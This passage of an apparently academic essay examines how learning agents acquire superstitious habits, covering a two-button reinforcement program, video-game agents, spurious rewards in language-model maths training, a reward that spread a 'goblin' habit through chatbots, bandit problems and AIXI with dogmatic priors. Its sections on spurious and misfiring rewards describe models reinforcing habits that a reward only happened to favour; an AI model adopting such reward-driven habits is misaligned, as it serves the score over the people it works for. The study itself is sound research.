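B can overtake A only if random picks first bring the two counts level. The chance that this ever happens is 0.05/0.95, or about 5 per cent. So in about 95 per cent of runs, the first coin toss permanently settles which button the program favours.

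After 100 rounds the program rates B less than half as highly as A, although pressing B has always produced a reward. By 1,000 rounds it rates them almost equally, but its superstitious behaviour hasn't changed, and it still presses A in 95 rounds out of 100.

This fault is easy to repair. If the program recorded the average reward from each button, one press of B would make the two estimates equal. Starting both estimates at 1 would also work.

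### "Superstition" in the Network

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, saw something similar in a program that learned to play video games. They used A2C, then a popular learning algorithm, in which one part of a neural network chooses actions and another predicts future reward. Training makes an action more likely if the reward that follows is higher than predicted. They designed four games to mislead a learner and trained five agents from different random starting points on each version.

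Most of the failures had nothing to do with superstition. In *DeceptiCoins*, taking a few nearby coins cuts the agent off from a larger number further away, and on the biggest level the agents took the nearby coins. In *WaferThinMints*, each mint is worth a point until the agent is full at nine, and the next one kills it. The agents' average score was below zero. In *Flower*, a flower's value grows from zero to ten points if the agent leaves it alone. As the agents got quicker at picking, the flowers had no time to grow and the agents' scores fell.

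The superstition appeared in *Invest*, a game where the agent can give points to three bankers, who each return more after a delay. The green banker, for example, turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps. All five agents learned to invest with the green banker, run to a far corner of the board and wait there until he came back. Some always went to the top corner and others to the bottom. They would have scored more by waiting next to the banker, because they could have reinvested sooner. The agents averaged about 70 points. Six planning programs could look ahead using a model of the game. The best of them averaged 190, and the other five scored under 20.

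Bontrager and colleagues suppose that early in training each agent wandered off after investing and happened to be in its corner when the payment arrived. Training then reinforced the trip to the corner along with the investment. An agent that stopped investing would lose the payment, but little in training discouraged the trip.

They compared this with Skinner's pigeons and said he thought the birds assumed their dances brought the food, which goes further than what he wrote. The agents fit Skinner's theory better than his pigeons do, because the choice of corner varied by accident from one agent to the next, while the pigeons in the later experiments mostly did the same thing.

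Bontrager and colleagues also raise another possible explanation. The run to the corner took about as long as the green banker's delay, so the network could have used the agent's position on the board to time the delay. If so, the trip was useful to the agent, even though waiting by the banker would have been better. When they retrained the agent, it behaved the same way but waited in a different place, which fits both explanations. Changing the banker's delay after training would help to distinguish them.

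### Causal confusion

A program can also mistake an effect for a cause without receiving any reward. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine studied programs that learn by copying recordings of an expert. Their main example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light reliably predicts that the driver will be braking a moment later, so a program that copies the driver may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore a pedestrian in the road. It matches the recordings very well but fails on the road, because the light doesn't come on until the program brakes. De Haan and colleagues produced the same fault in Atari games by showing the previous action on the screen, and the programs played worse with this extra information. They corrected the fault by letting the program test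 its guesses, either by acting in the game or by asking the expert what to do. Before such a test, the error is closer to a reasonable mistake than to a superstition, since the light and the braking did occur together in all the program's evidence.

### Rewarding a language model by coin toss

Developers now use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checking program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with progressively worse substitutes, including a coin toss. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, which scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, before this training.

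| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct marking. But models from other families, such as Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, gained little from the random rewards or got worse.

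Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code in its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Before the extra training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, and these were right 61 per cent of the time, far more often than its other answers. Under random rewards, the share with code rose as high as 96 per cent. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any extra training.

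In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that rewarding answers by coin toss strengthens a model's habits because of "clipping", a limit on how far one round of training can change the probability of each word. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so a coin toss is as likely to push a given answer down as up, and without the limit the pushes should cancel out. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent and a word has a probability of 0.9. The limit blocks any fall below 0.72, but it never blocks a rise, because a 20 per cent rise would take the probability to 1.08 and it cannot exceed 1. Since only downward pushes are ever cut short, words the model already tends to write become even more frequent. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards stopped giving reliable gains, and separate runs got better or worse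 by chance.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, replied that the test questions had leaked into the model's original training data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated questions. The figures for a Llama model were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a test published after the Qwen model, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero.

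Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. Wu and colleagues concluded that on MATH-500 the random rewards had mainly helped the model to recall memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results partly support this. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a competition whose questions were newer than the models' training data, training with rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

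Later work has not settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports Wu and colleagues and looks inside the model for a switch from reasoning to recall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) counters that the leak has been found only in test sets, and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly affects how varied the model's output is. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) describes a Llama model that improved with spurious rewards on two kinds of task while almost never writing code, so the Python habit can't be the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an OLMo model trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, whose scores differed greatly depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper suggests that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.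 *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review, considers the question open but finds agreement that a model's existing tendencies can matter more than the reward.

If that is right, the Qwen model resembles the two-button program. In both cases the reward carried no information about which action was better, and training favoured whatever was already frequent. Qwen's frequent habit happened to be a good one, at least on MATH-500, but the same process would presumably strengthen a useless habit just as well.

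### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a useless habit spread through the company's models. ChatGPT began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors, and its use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin". In 76 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, a training reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

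OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate when it was off. Some of the model's answers had also gone into later training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too.

Mentioning goblins did earn the model higher scores under the Nerdy personality, whereas Skinner's pigeons got food whatever they did. The model's habit is closer to that of Skinner's bowler, who affects the ball by twisting his arm while he holds it, but keeps twisting after he lets go. The model likewise kept mentioning goblins in conversations where nothing had ever rewarded it for doing so.

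### Whether a bad learning rule counts against a rational agent

The two-button program is not epistemically rational, because its estimates do not match its evidence. Suppose a Bayesian sees the same 100 rounds, in which 95 presses of A and 5 presses of B all paid. She starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the buttons share one payout rate or that each has its own, and she considers every rate equally likely. The first hypothesis gives these results a probability of 1/101, and the second gives them 1/96 × 1/6, or 1/576. By Bayes' rule, she is now 85 per cent confident that the buttons share a rate. The program rates B at 0.41 on the same evidence. The error comes from its learning rule, and a better rule would have avoided it.

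Moving an estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward takes very little memory or time and lets a program keep up with payouts that change, so someone might defend the rule as boundedly optimal. Biologists have made a similar case for superstitious behaviour in animals. The defence is weak here because starting the estimates at 1 would have taken no extra memory or time. It may be stronger for large neural networks, where nobody knows how to prevent every accidental habit with reasonable effort.

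The program's behaviour is also a poor guide to whether it is rational. The Bayesian might press A forever too, without making a mistake, because she has nothing to gain by switching. The agents in *Invest*, by contrast, lost points by going to the corner, so they were choosing poor means to the only goal their training gave them.

So none of these cases is evidence that an ideally rational agent would be superstitious. But they are relevant to the machines that companies build, because developers train them with rules of this kind, and a very capable system can still have habits it learned from an irrelevant reward.

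Even the Bayesian depends on the program's exploration. She could reach 85 per cent only because the program pressed B five times. If it had pressed A all 100 times, both hypotheses would have given the results a probability of 1/101, and she would still be undecided.

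## From 1974: false beliefs that a careful learner never tests

A learner that updates its beliefs perfectly can still be wrong forever, because it sees only the results of what it does. Trying an alternative means giving up the reward from its usual choice, so a rational learner may eventually stop trying alternatives. If its results up to then happen to be misleading, it keeps a false belief that more trials would have corrected.

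Statisticians call the choice between options with unknown payoffs a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces the problem to a 1933 paper by the Yale biostatistician William Thompson. It went unsolved for decades. Peter Whittle, a mathematician who later worked on it, recalled that it so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as sabotage.

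### A robot tests its charm

Suppose a robot has always worn a charm, and long experience shows that it succeeds at its task 60 per cent of the time. It has never tried the task without the charm. It considers two hypotheses, which it thinks are equally likely. The first is that the charm gets in the way, and the robot would succeed 75 per cent of the time without it. The second is that the charm helps, and the robot would succeed only 25 per cent of the time without it. The first hypothesis is true.

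When the robot first takes the charm off, it expects its success rate to fall from 60 per cent to 50 per cent. But if it finds that the charm is a hindrance, it gains 15 percentage points on every later attempt. How much the later gains are worth depends on the robot's patience, which economists express as a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a success on the next attempt is worth 0.9 of a success now, a success on the one after that is worth 0.81, and so on.

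By this measure, wearing the charm forever is worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 6 successes. The best policy, worth about 6.2, is to take the charm off, leave it off until failures outnumber successes, and then put it back on for good.

If the first attempt without the charm fails, the robot lowers its credence that the charm hinders from 0.5 to 0.25 by Bayes' rule, because failure is three times as likely if the charm helps as if it hinders. The robot now expects to succeed only 37.5 per cent of the time without the charm. It expects to lose more than it gains from further testing, so it puts the charm back on. Later attempts only give it evidence about working with the charm, which it already understood, so its credence stays at 0.25 for ever.

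The robot has a one in four chance of giving up the better option after its first attempt. It can also give up later, for instance after a success and two failures. In total, it gives up the better option in a third of cases. The table shows how the best policy changes with patience.

| Discount factor | Excess of failures at which the robot gives up | Chance that it gives up the better option | Its confidence by then that the charm helps |
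|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 33% | 75% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 3.7% | 96.4% |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

A more patient robot makes the mistake less often, but is more confident when it does. As long as it discounts the future at all, the chance of a permanent mistake never reaches zero. Jacko describes a school of statisticians, followers of Herbert Robbins, who avoid the problem by ranking the discovery of the better option above any successes along the way. A robot that values early successes more than later ones has a different goal and no reason to adopt theirs.

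### The seller who drops the right price

Michael Rothschild brought the problem into economics in 1974 with *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. The learner is a seller who doesn't know how many customers would pay a high price, and each price is like an arm of the slot machine. Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the best possible policy may still settle on the wrong price and never find out.

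Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, reduce this to two customers who arrive one after the other. Each will pay 1 with some unknown probability, and otherwise will pay only a lower price, say 0.52. If the seller thinks every value of that probability is equally likely, she expects to earn 0.5 from the first customer by charging 1, slightly less than the 0.52 she could be sure of. But a sale would raise her estimate of the probability to two-thirds, so she would charge the second customer 1 as well, while a refusal would lower it to one-third, so she would charge 0.52. She therefore tries the high price first, because she expects to earn about 1.09 in total that way and 1.04 by charging both customers 0.52.

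If four customers in five would really pay 1, the first customer still has a one in five chance of refusing. If that happens, the seller charges the second customer 0.52, even though a price of 1 would earn 0.8 on average.

Loginova and Taylor study a returning customer. If he knows that the seller is learning about him, he may refuse a high price he would have been willing to pay, so that she charges him less next time. They find that the seller then often does best by setting prices from which she learns nothing. A pricing program that learns from its customers could have the same problem, however well it reasons.

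### The hot stove effect

The robot's mistakes about working without the charm are permanent only if it is too pessimistic, because it then stops working that way and gets no evidence to correct it. If it is too optimistic, it keeps working without the charm and discovers its mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They showed that any process of repeating what has worked is biased against risky or new options.

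A learner can form a biased belief without avoiding the option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries something twice, then tries it ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. The true average is zero. If the first two results average +1, ten more results bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If they average −1, one more result raises it only to −2/3. When the results have a standard deviation of 1, the learner's final average is below zero 58.7 per cent of the time, even though he calculates it correctly.

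Denrell proves that a Bayesian, who allows for the size of her sample, escapes the bias only on average. Suppose that 600 robots with a discount factor of 0.9 try working without the charm, which hinders 300 of them and helps the other 300. Of the 300 it hinders, 200 discover this and 100 give up working without it too soon. All 300 it helps also give up, correctly. The average credence that the charm hinders is still 0.5, as it was at the start, but 400 of the 600 robots now think worse of working without the charm than they did before they tried it.

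Denrell and March also found that slow, imprecise or forgetful learners suffer less from the effect, because they are less quick to drop an option after a bad result. But they also stay longer with options that really are bad. A machine that has a perfect memory and adjusts at once lacks this protection against the effect.

### Beliefs that produce their own confirmation

In 1993, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine extended the idea to several learners at once by defining self-confirming equilibrium. In it, each player does what is best given his beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens while everyone plays this way but may be false about things that never happen. Nash equilibrium, the more familiar idea in game theory, is stricter because each player must also be right about what would happen if he alone acted differently.

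*Learning and Friends*, a chapter from a book on behavioural economics, gives the example of a government that wrongly believes low inflation causes high unemployment. It dislikes unemployment more than inflation, so it keeps inflation high and never sees what low inflation would do. In real economies, inflation is sometimes low by accident, which provides some evidence of its effects. The chapter cites Sargent, Williams and Zhao, who use a similar model to explain why the US Federal Reserve took so long to bring inflation under control.

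A learner whose prior excludes the truth can get stuck in a similar way. In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) show that such a learner can settle only into a form of Berk–Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the learner's action is the best one given its beliefs, and no other beliefs it considers better fit the data that action produces.

### Hammurabi's river

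Under the second law in the Code of Hammurabi, from ancient Babylon, an accused man must leap into the river. If he sinks, his accuser takes his house. If he escapes unhurt, the accuser is put to death and the accused takes the accuser's house. The law seems to be based on the belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) asked why anyone would need such an elaborate procedure. If people will believe that about a river, the authorities could have told them instead that lightning strikes criminals, which would require no witnesses or judges.

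The model has two players, a suspect and an accuser. The suspect chooses whether to commit a crime. If he does, the accuser must name either him or an innocent enemy of hers. Whoever she names goes into the river, and if that person survives, the judges punish the accuser. In reality the river drowns the guilty and the innocent at the same rate, but the accuser believes that it never drowns the innocent.

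For example, let the river drown half of those who enter it. Let punishment cost either player 10, and let a crime be worth 2 to the suspect and a false accusation 2 to the accuser. If accusers tell the truth, a crime earns the suspect 2 and costs him 5 on average, so he is better off obeying the law. The accuser's position looks like this:

| Her choice | What she expects | What she would really get on average |
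|---|---|---|
| Name the guilty man | −5 | −5 |
| Name an innocent enemy | −8 | −3 |

The accuser is right about what follows an honest accusation but wrong about what follows a false one. She would do better to lie, but her false belief about the river keeps her honest, and her honesty deters the suspect from crime even if the suspect doesn't share that belief.

The players in the 2005 draft of *Superstition and Rational Learning* are patient Bayesians. They grow up hearing that the norm is true and start adult life thinking it very likely but not certain, so enough contrary evidence would change their minds. New generations keep replacing old ones. Each player meets strangers at random and observes only what happens in his own games.

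Under the lightning norm, a patient young person has a reason to commit a few crimes and see what happens. If the norm is false, he can start profiting from crime at once and continue for the rest of his life. Lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, so most young people who try crime go on to a life of it, and the norm collapses.

Under the river norm, young suspects also experiment with crime, but accusers name them truthfully and half of them drown in the river. (In the model, drowning is only a large loss, and the player returns for the next round.) They correctly conclude that crime isn't worth committing. An accuser could discover that her belief is false only by lying, and she can try that only after a crime. Since older people have stopped committing crimes, she rarely gets the chance.

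Whether a test is worth the risk depends on how often she accuses people. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the river treats everyone alike, and that one lie would settle the question. She expects one lie to leave her 2.5 worse off than telling the truth. With a daily discount factor of 0.99 and an accusation every day, the expected gain from what she might learn would be about 20, so she would run the test. If she made an accusation only every hundred days, the gain would be about 0.1, and she would not.

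Fudenberg and Levine prove that more patience need not solve this, even though a patient enough accuser would wait a hundred days. However patient people are, the share of their lives that they spend on experimental crimes shrinks towards zero as their lives get longer. Accusers therefore get their turn less and less often, and with suitable priors they never experiment.

Fudenberg and Levine describe the difference between the two norms as a distance from normal play, in which nobody commits a crime. A player can find out about lightning through one departure, a crime. Learning what happens to innocent people in the river takes two departures, a crime and then a false accusation. Patient learners explore one departure from normal play but may never explore two.

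They also consider a version with no river, in which the judges believe whatever the accuser says and she risks nothing. The suspect may believe she will tell the truth, but his first few crimes will show him that she lies. So the system works only if the river frightens the accuser. An earlier version of the paper, *Steady State Learning and the Code of Hammurabi* (2004), concluded that Hammurabi had used as much superstition as patient rational learning allows.

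In the model, the belief can last but doesn't have to. A society in which everyone commits crimes and every accuser lies is just as stable. Fudenberg and Levine also acknowledge that people may experiment for other reasons, and that an accuser who is secretly the criminal would get to play more often. Babylonians must also have seen innocent swimmers drown. A believer could answer that the river judges people only at trials, but anyone who took ordinary drownings as evidence would have lost some confidence in the belief without accusing anybody.

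### Irrational, or only unlucky

Fudenberg and Levine call any objectively false belief a superstition, so the robot with the charm is superstitious by their definition. It is not superstitious in the strict sense, because its attempts without the charm went badly, which gave its belief some support.

Its degree of confidence is also right. Of the 400 robots that ended up wearing the charm permanently, 100 were mistaken, and all 400 estimated a 25 per cent chance that they were mistaken. The 100 reasoned exactly as the other 300 did but were unlucky, and no robot could have told from its own results which group it belonged to.

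The accuser is harder to excuse. She has seen how often the river drowns the guilty, but she has never seen an innocent person go in. Her near-certainty about the innocent comes from her upbringing. If her elders' word counts as evidence, she has made an honest mistake, though they never tested the belief either. If it doesn't, her belief is a superstition in the strict sense, and whether she is irrational depends on whether a coherent prior can be unreasonable in itself, which strict subjectivists deny and defenders of uniqueness accept. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging opinions doesn't settle the question, because she and an equally honest sceptic would agree about everything they were ever going to see.

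### Ignoring weak evidence

The robot and the accuser use all the evidence they get. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, studies agents who discard some of it. He was struck that nurses on maternity wards believe a full moon brings more births, although they see evidence against this all the time.

His agent has a very small memory, a single tally that runs, for example, from −2 to +2. Evidence for a theory moves the tally up one step and evidence against moves it down one, however strong or weak the evidence is. The agent's odds on the theory are its prior odds multiplied by a fixed number for each step. The agent can ignore evidence below a certain strength. This usually helps, because weak evidence moves the tally up and down almost at random and obscures the effect of strong evidence. The agent has to use one rule for all the questions it meets,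 so it adopts the one that works best on average.

The rule fails when the evidence for a theory is rare and strong while the evidence against it is common and weak. Suppose one night in ten on the ward is busy, whatever the moon, but the lunar theory predicts two in ten at full moon. A busy full-moon night is twice as likely if the theory is true, a quiet one is only 1.125 times as likely if it is false, and other nights are no evidence either way. Over a hundred full moons, or about eight years, a nurse might see ten busy nights and ninety quiet ones. If she started at even odds and used Bayes' rule, she would end at about 39 to 1 against the theory. If she ignores the quiet nights as too weak to count, she gets ten pieces of evidence for the theory and none against. Her tally reaches +2 and stays there. If each step multiplies the odds by three, she ends up 90 per cent confident in the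 theory.

Compte notes that an agent who knew how this filter worked would not be fooled, since she would expect the evidence to look one-sided either way. Judging the evidence in large batches also helps, because ninety quiet nights taken together are strong evidence.

The nurse's belief does not match what she saw, so she fails the epistemic test that the unlucky robot passed. Her rule may still be the best one for someone with so little memory. Limited memory would not justify the same mistake in a machine that stores every night's figures, but a machine that saves space by keeping only the striking events could make it too.

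### Which remedies a machine would have

The robot with the charm could correct its mistake with almost no loss of performance. Once it had put the charm back on, it could remove it for one attempt in every hundred, forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, all these tests together would lose it at most about a hundred-thousandth of a success, and they would eventually reveal the truth. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, prove a general result of this kind. There is always a policy that performs as close to optimally as one likes and still learns whatever the data could reveal, although other policies that perform just as well can lead to very different beliefs. In such cases, a designer can therefore get true beliefs with little loss of performance, but has to make them an explicit goal. Even the two-button program, which explores at random in one round out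 of ten, would keep testing the charm forever, whereas the ideal learner stops.

Experiments can be dangerous. The accuser risks her life by lying, and a robot might destroy its only body. A machine with a dogmatic prior expects lasting punishment for any departure from one policy, so it would consider even a harmless test ruinous.

Machines can pool their results much more easily than people can. If a hundred identical robots each took the charm off once, they would expect to lose ten successes in total, and the number of successes would almost certainly be close enough to 75 or 25 to settle the question. But pooling helps only if somebody runs the test. A thousand copies of the accuser, all equally sure about the river, would never test their belief and so would have no results to pool.

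Learners can also form false beliefs from other people's records. *Mislearning from censored data* (He, 2022) studies people who learn from predecessors who stopped as soon as they got a good enough result. The records therefore contain runs of bad luck but no runs of good luck. Readers who commit the gambler's fallacy, wrongly expecting luck to reverse itself, become too pessimistic.

A machine can safely try dangerous actions in a simulator, but the results are only as accurate as the beliefs used to build it. If the accuser built a simulator from her own beliefs, the simulated river would spare the innocent every time. A simulator based on the physics of water and bodies would reveal her mistake, because guilt isn't a variable in its equations.

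A program that learns only from existing records has the fewest ways to correct a false belief, because it can't run experiments. If a hospital has given every patient a certain drug, its records include no patients who went without it, so the program can't learn from them whether the drug works, however carefully it updates its beliefs.

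## From 2000: a mathematically ideal machine that can be superstitious

A learner can keep a false belief because its prior leaves out the truth. One remedy is a prior that includes everything a computer could generate. Ray Solomonoff published such a universal prior in 1964, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter used it to define AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI has unlimited computing power, updates exactly by Bayes' rule and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Even so, with some universal priors it can follow a superstition forever.

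### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's learner predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, which could record anything, including whether a charm worked. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could be producing the string, each written as a series of bits in one fixed programming language. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations start with more weight than complicated ones, but none starts at zero.

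In an ordinary programming language, such a prior gives little weight to the hypothesis that a charm does nothing for a thousand trials and then begins to work. A program for "works from trial 1,037 onwards" has to include the number, which typically takes ten bits or more, so it starts with at most about a thousandth of the weight of "never works", whose program can be very short.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If no chance is involved in producing the string, this length also limits how many wrong predictions the learner will ever make. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reviews this result. In a simplified version of the argument, the learner predicts whichever digit has more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, it discards the programs that were also wrong, which have at least half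 of the remaining weight. After 21 errors, the remaining programs would have a total weight of at most 2⁻²¹. But if a 20-bit program is producing the string, that program alone has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and the learner never discards it, so there can be at most 20 errors.

The choice of programming language matters little here. Someone could design a language in which "the charm always works" takes one bit and every ordinary program has to start with 50 extra bits. The learner would start out very superstitious, but the limit on its errors would rise by only 50. The limit doesn't restrict when the errors happen, so they might come late, but they must eventually stop.

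### From predicting to acting

AIXI's hypotheses are environments, which are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. Its overall forecast is a weighted average of their forecasts:

$$\xi(e \mid a) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e \mid a)$$

Here ν stands for an environment, K(ν) for the length of the shortest program for it, a for the agent's actions and e for the observations and rewards that follow. The value of a policy is the expected weighted average of its future rewards, with less weight on later ones. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values do too. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under ξ.

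*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains the sense in which AIXI is optimal. No other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the prior, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment. AIXI also learns to predict accurately what its own policy will earn. However, as Leike and Hutter point out, it generally does not learn the value of actions it never takes, which allows self-confirming beliefs to survive.

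According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), AIXI implicitly solves the problem of exploration because it evaluates every possible future before it acts. But it weighs those futures by its prior, so if the prior makes every experiment look ruinous, perfect planning leads AIXI to avoid experimenting.

### The dogmatic prior, step by step

Leike and Hutter's Theorem 7 shows how to construct such a prior. The construction can start from any policy π that a program could carry out, however foolish. Suppose π is "always wear the charm", and a robot succeeds 30 per cent of the time with the charm and 90 per cent of the time without it. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0.

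The construction takes any universal prior, with its forecast ξ, and adds an environment called hell. As long as the agent follows π, hell gives observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. Once the agent first departs from π, hell gives zero reward forever. A program that can carry out π can also detect departures from it, so hell is one of the environments a universal prior must include.

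The next step is to choose a small number ε, here 0.1. The new prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, or 0.05. Only the ratio of these weights, ten to one, matters. Every environment that had some probability before still has some, so the new prior is also universal.

Now let the robot wear its charm for any number of attempts, and let h be the record of what happened. While the robot obeys π, hell and the original mixture give every possible record the same probability, ξ(h). By Bayes' rule, its credence in hell is

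$$P(\text{hell} \mid h) = \frac{0.5\,\xi(h)}{0.5\,\xi(h) + 0.05\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1.1} \approx 0.91.$$

The term ξ(h) cancels, so obedience can never change the credence, which stays at 0.91 from the first day through the millionth attempt. The robot still learns how often it succeeds with the charm, because hell and the original mixture assign the same probabilities to those outcomes.

It remains to compare the robot's options. If it keeps the charm on, hell never punishes it, so it expects what it would expect under the original prior. After enough attempts, that is about 0.3. If it takes the charm off, it expects nothing with probability 0.91, and even in the best case it expects a reward of 1 at every step with the remaining probability:

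$$V(\text{depart}) \le 0.91 \times 0 + 0.091 \times 1 = 0.091.$$

The robot therefore keeps the charm on for as long as it expects wearing it to be worth more than 0.1. A long run of early failures might lead it to take the charm off. Otherwise it keeps succeeding 30 per cent of the time and never discovers that it could succeed 90 per cent of the time.

The smaller ε is, the less a policy has to be worth for the agent to keep it. If ε is 0.01, the agent gives hell a probability of 0.99 and keeps any policy it expects to be worth more than 0.01.

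This robot has made none of the mistakes that kept other learners from the truth. It calculates without error, and it rules nothing out, since it gives hell a probability of 0.91 and not 1. It has had no bad luck with taking the charm off, because it has never tried it. Yet it believes that taking the charm off will very probably bring lasting punishment. This belief is false and nothing the robot has observed supports it, so it is a superstition in the strict sense. Strict subjectivists have to call the robot perfectly rational, though defenders of uniqueness can still blame its prior.

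The superstition survives only because an ideal agent never acts by accident. A single accidental departure from the charm would end it. In hell, the robot gets no reward after a departure, so its first success without the charm would reduce the probability of hell to zero. A few failures before that success would not send the robot back to the charm, because in hell it would still get no reward whatever it did.

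Leike and Hutter also apply the theorem to prediction. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and π is a policy that gets only every third digit right. An agent with a dogmatic prior for π follows it and earns a third of the possible reward, which is worse than random guessing. It could do much better if it only watched the digits and reported its forecasts, because the original mixture keeps one-eleventh of the total weight and the dogma would therefore add at most four errors. When the agent acts, the dogma can make it lose reward forever.

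Another of their priors makes an agent with two possible actions and a fixed lifespan fatalistic. In the programming language behind this prior, every program begins with one bit for each step of the agent's life. A 1 swaps the effects of the two actions at that step, and a 0 leaves them as they are. All sequences of these bits are equally likely, so the agent thinks pressing "left" has an even chance of counting as "right". It can learn nothing about the next bit from earlier steps. It therefore believes that nothing it does makes any difference, so any behaviour is optimal by its own beliefs.

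### Whether the prior is too contrived to matter

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose such a prior. In an ordinary programming language, a program that punishes a robot for taking off its charm is about as long as one that rewards it for doing so, so the two get similar weights and their effects roughly cancel. The dogmatic prior upsets this balance by giving one arbitrary punishment ten times as much weight as everything else combined.

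Leike and Hutter agree that the priors they construct are unnatural, but reply that nobody knows what a natural one would be. A universal prior depends on a choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. In 2010 Markus Müller imagined moving at random from machine to machine, going more often to those that the current machine can easily simulate. He hoped that the process would visit certain machines more often in the long run, but it has no stable long-run frequencies.

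Another proposal is to accept only languages that translate easily into an ordinary one and back. The dogmatic language does well on this test. With ε at 0.1, a four-bit prefix is enough to run any ordinary program on the dogmatic machine. In the other direction, the translator has to contain a description of π, but this can be as short as "always wear the charm". The test would therefore exclude dogmas about complicated policies more easily than dogmas about simple ones. To apply it, we would also need to know already which language counts as ordinary.

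*From AGI to ASI* takes a more favourable view of Solomonoff's prior, calling it "not an arbitrary choice" because algorithmic information theory provides a mathematical reason for preferring simple environments. That is a good reason to prefer short programs to long ones, but it doesn't determine which language to measure their length in, and the dogmatic prior depends on the freedom to choose that language.

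The other results in AIXI's favour depend on the same choice or prove very little. In 2007, Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can get almost the lowest possible score if the test uses a different one, and under some universal prior, doing nothing gets almost the highest. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any rival policy there is some environment that rewards the original and punishes the rival.

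The theorem does not estimate how likely a dogmatic prior is, and a designer who used a familiar language would almost certainly avoid this one. But even a sensible prior would not solve the whole problem. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that an agent maximising expected reward under any prior that excludes no environment explores too little to guarantee good behaviour everywhere. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a related proof by Lattimore and Hutter that for every policy without randomness, including AIXI, there is a computable environment in which it does not reliably come within a quarter of the reward scale of the best possible performance, however long it has to learn.

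### Exploration and what it costs

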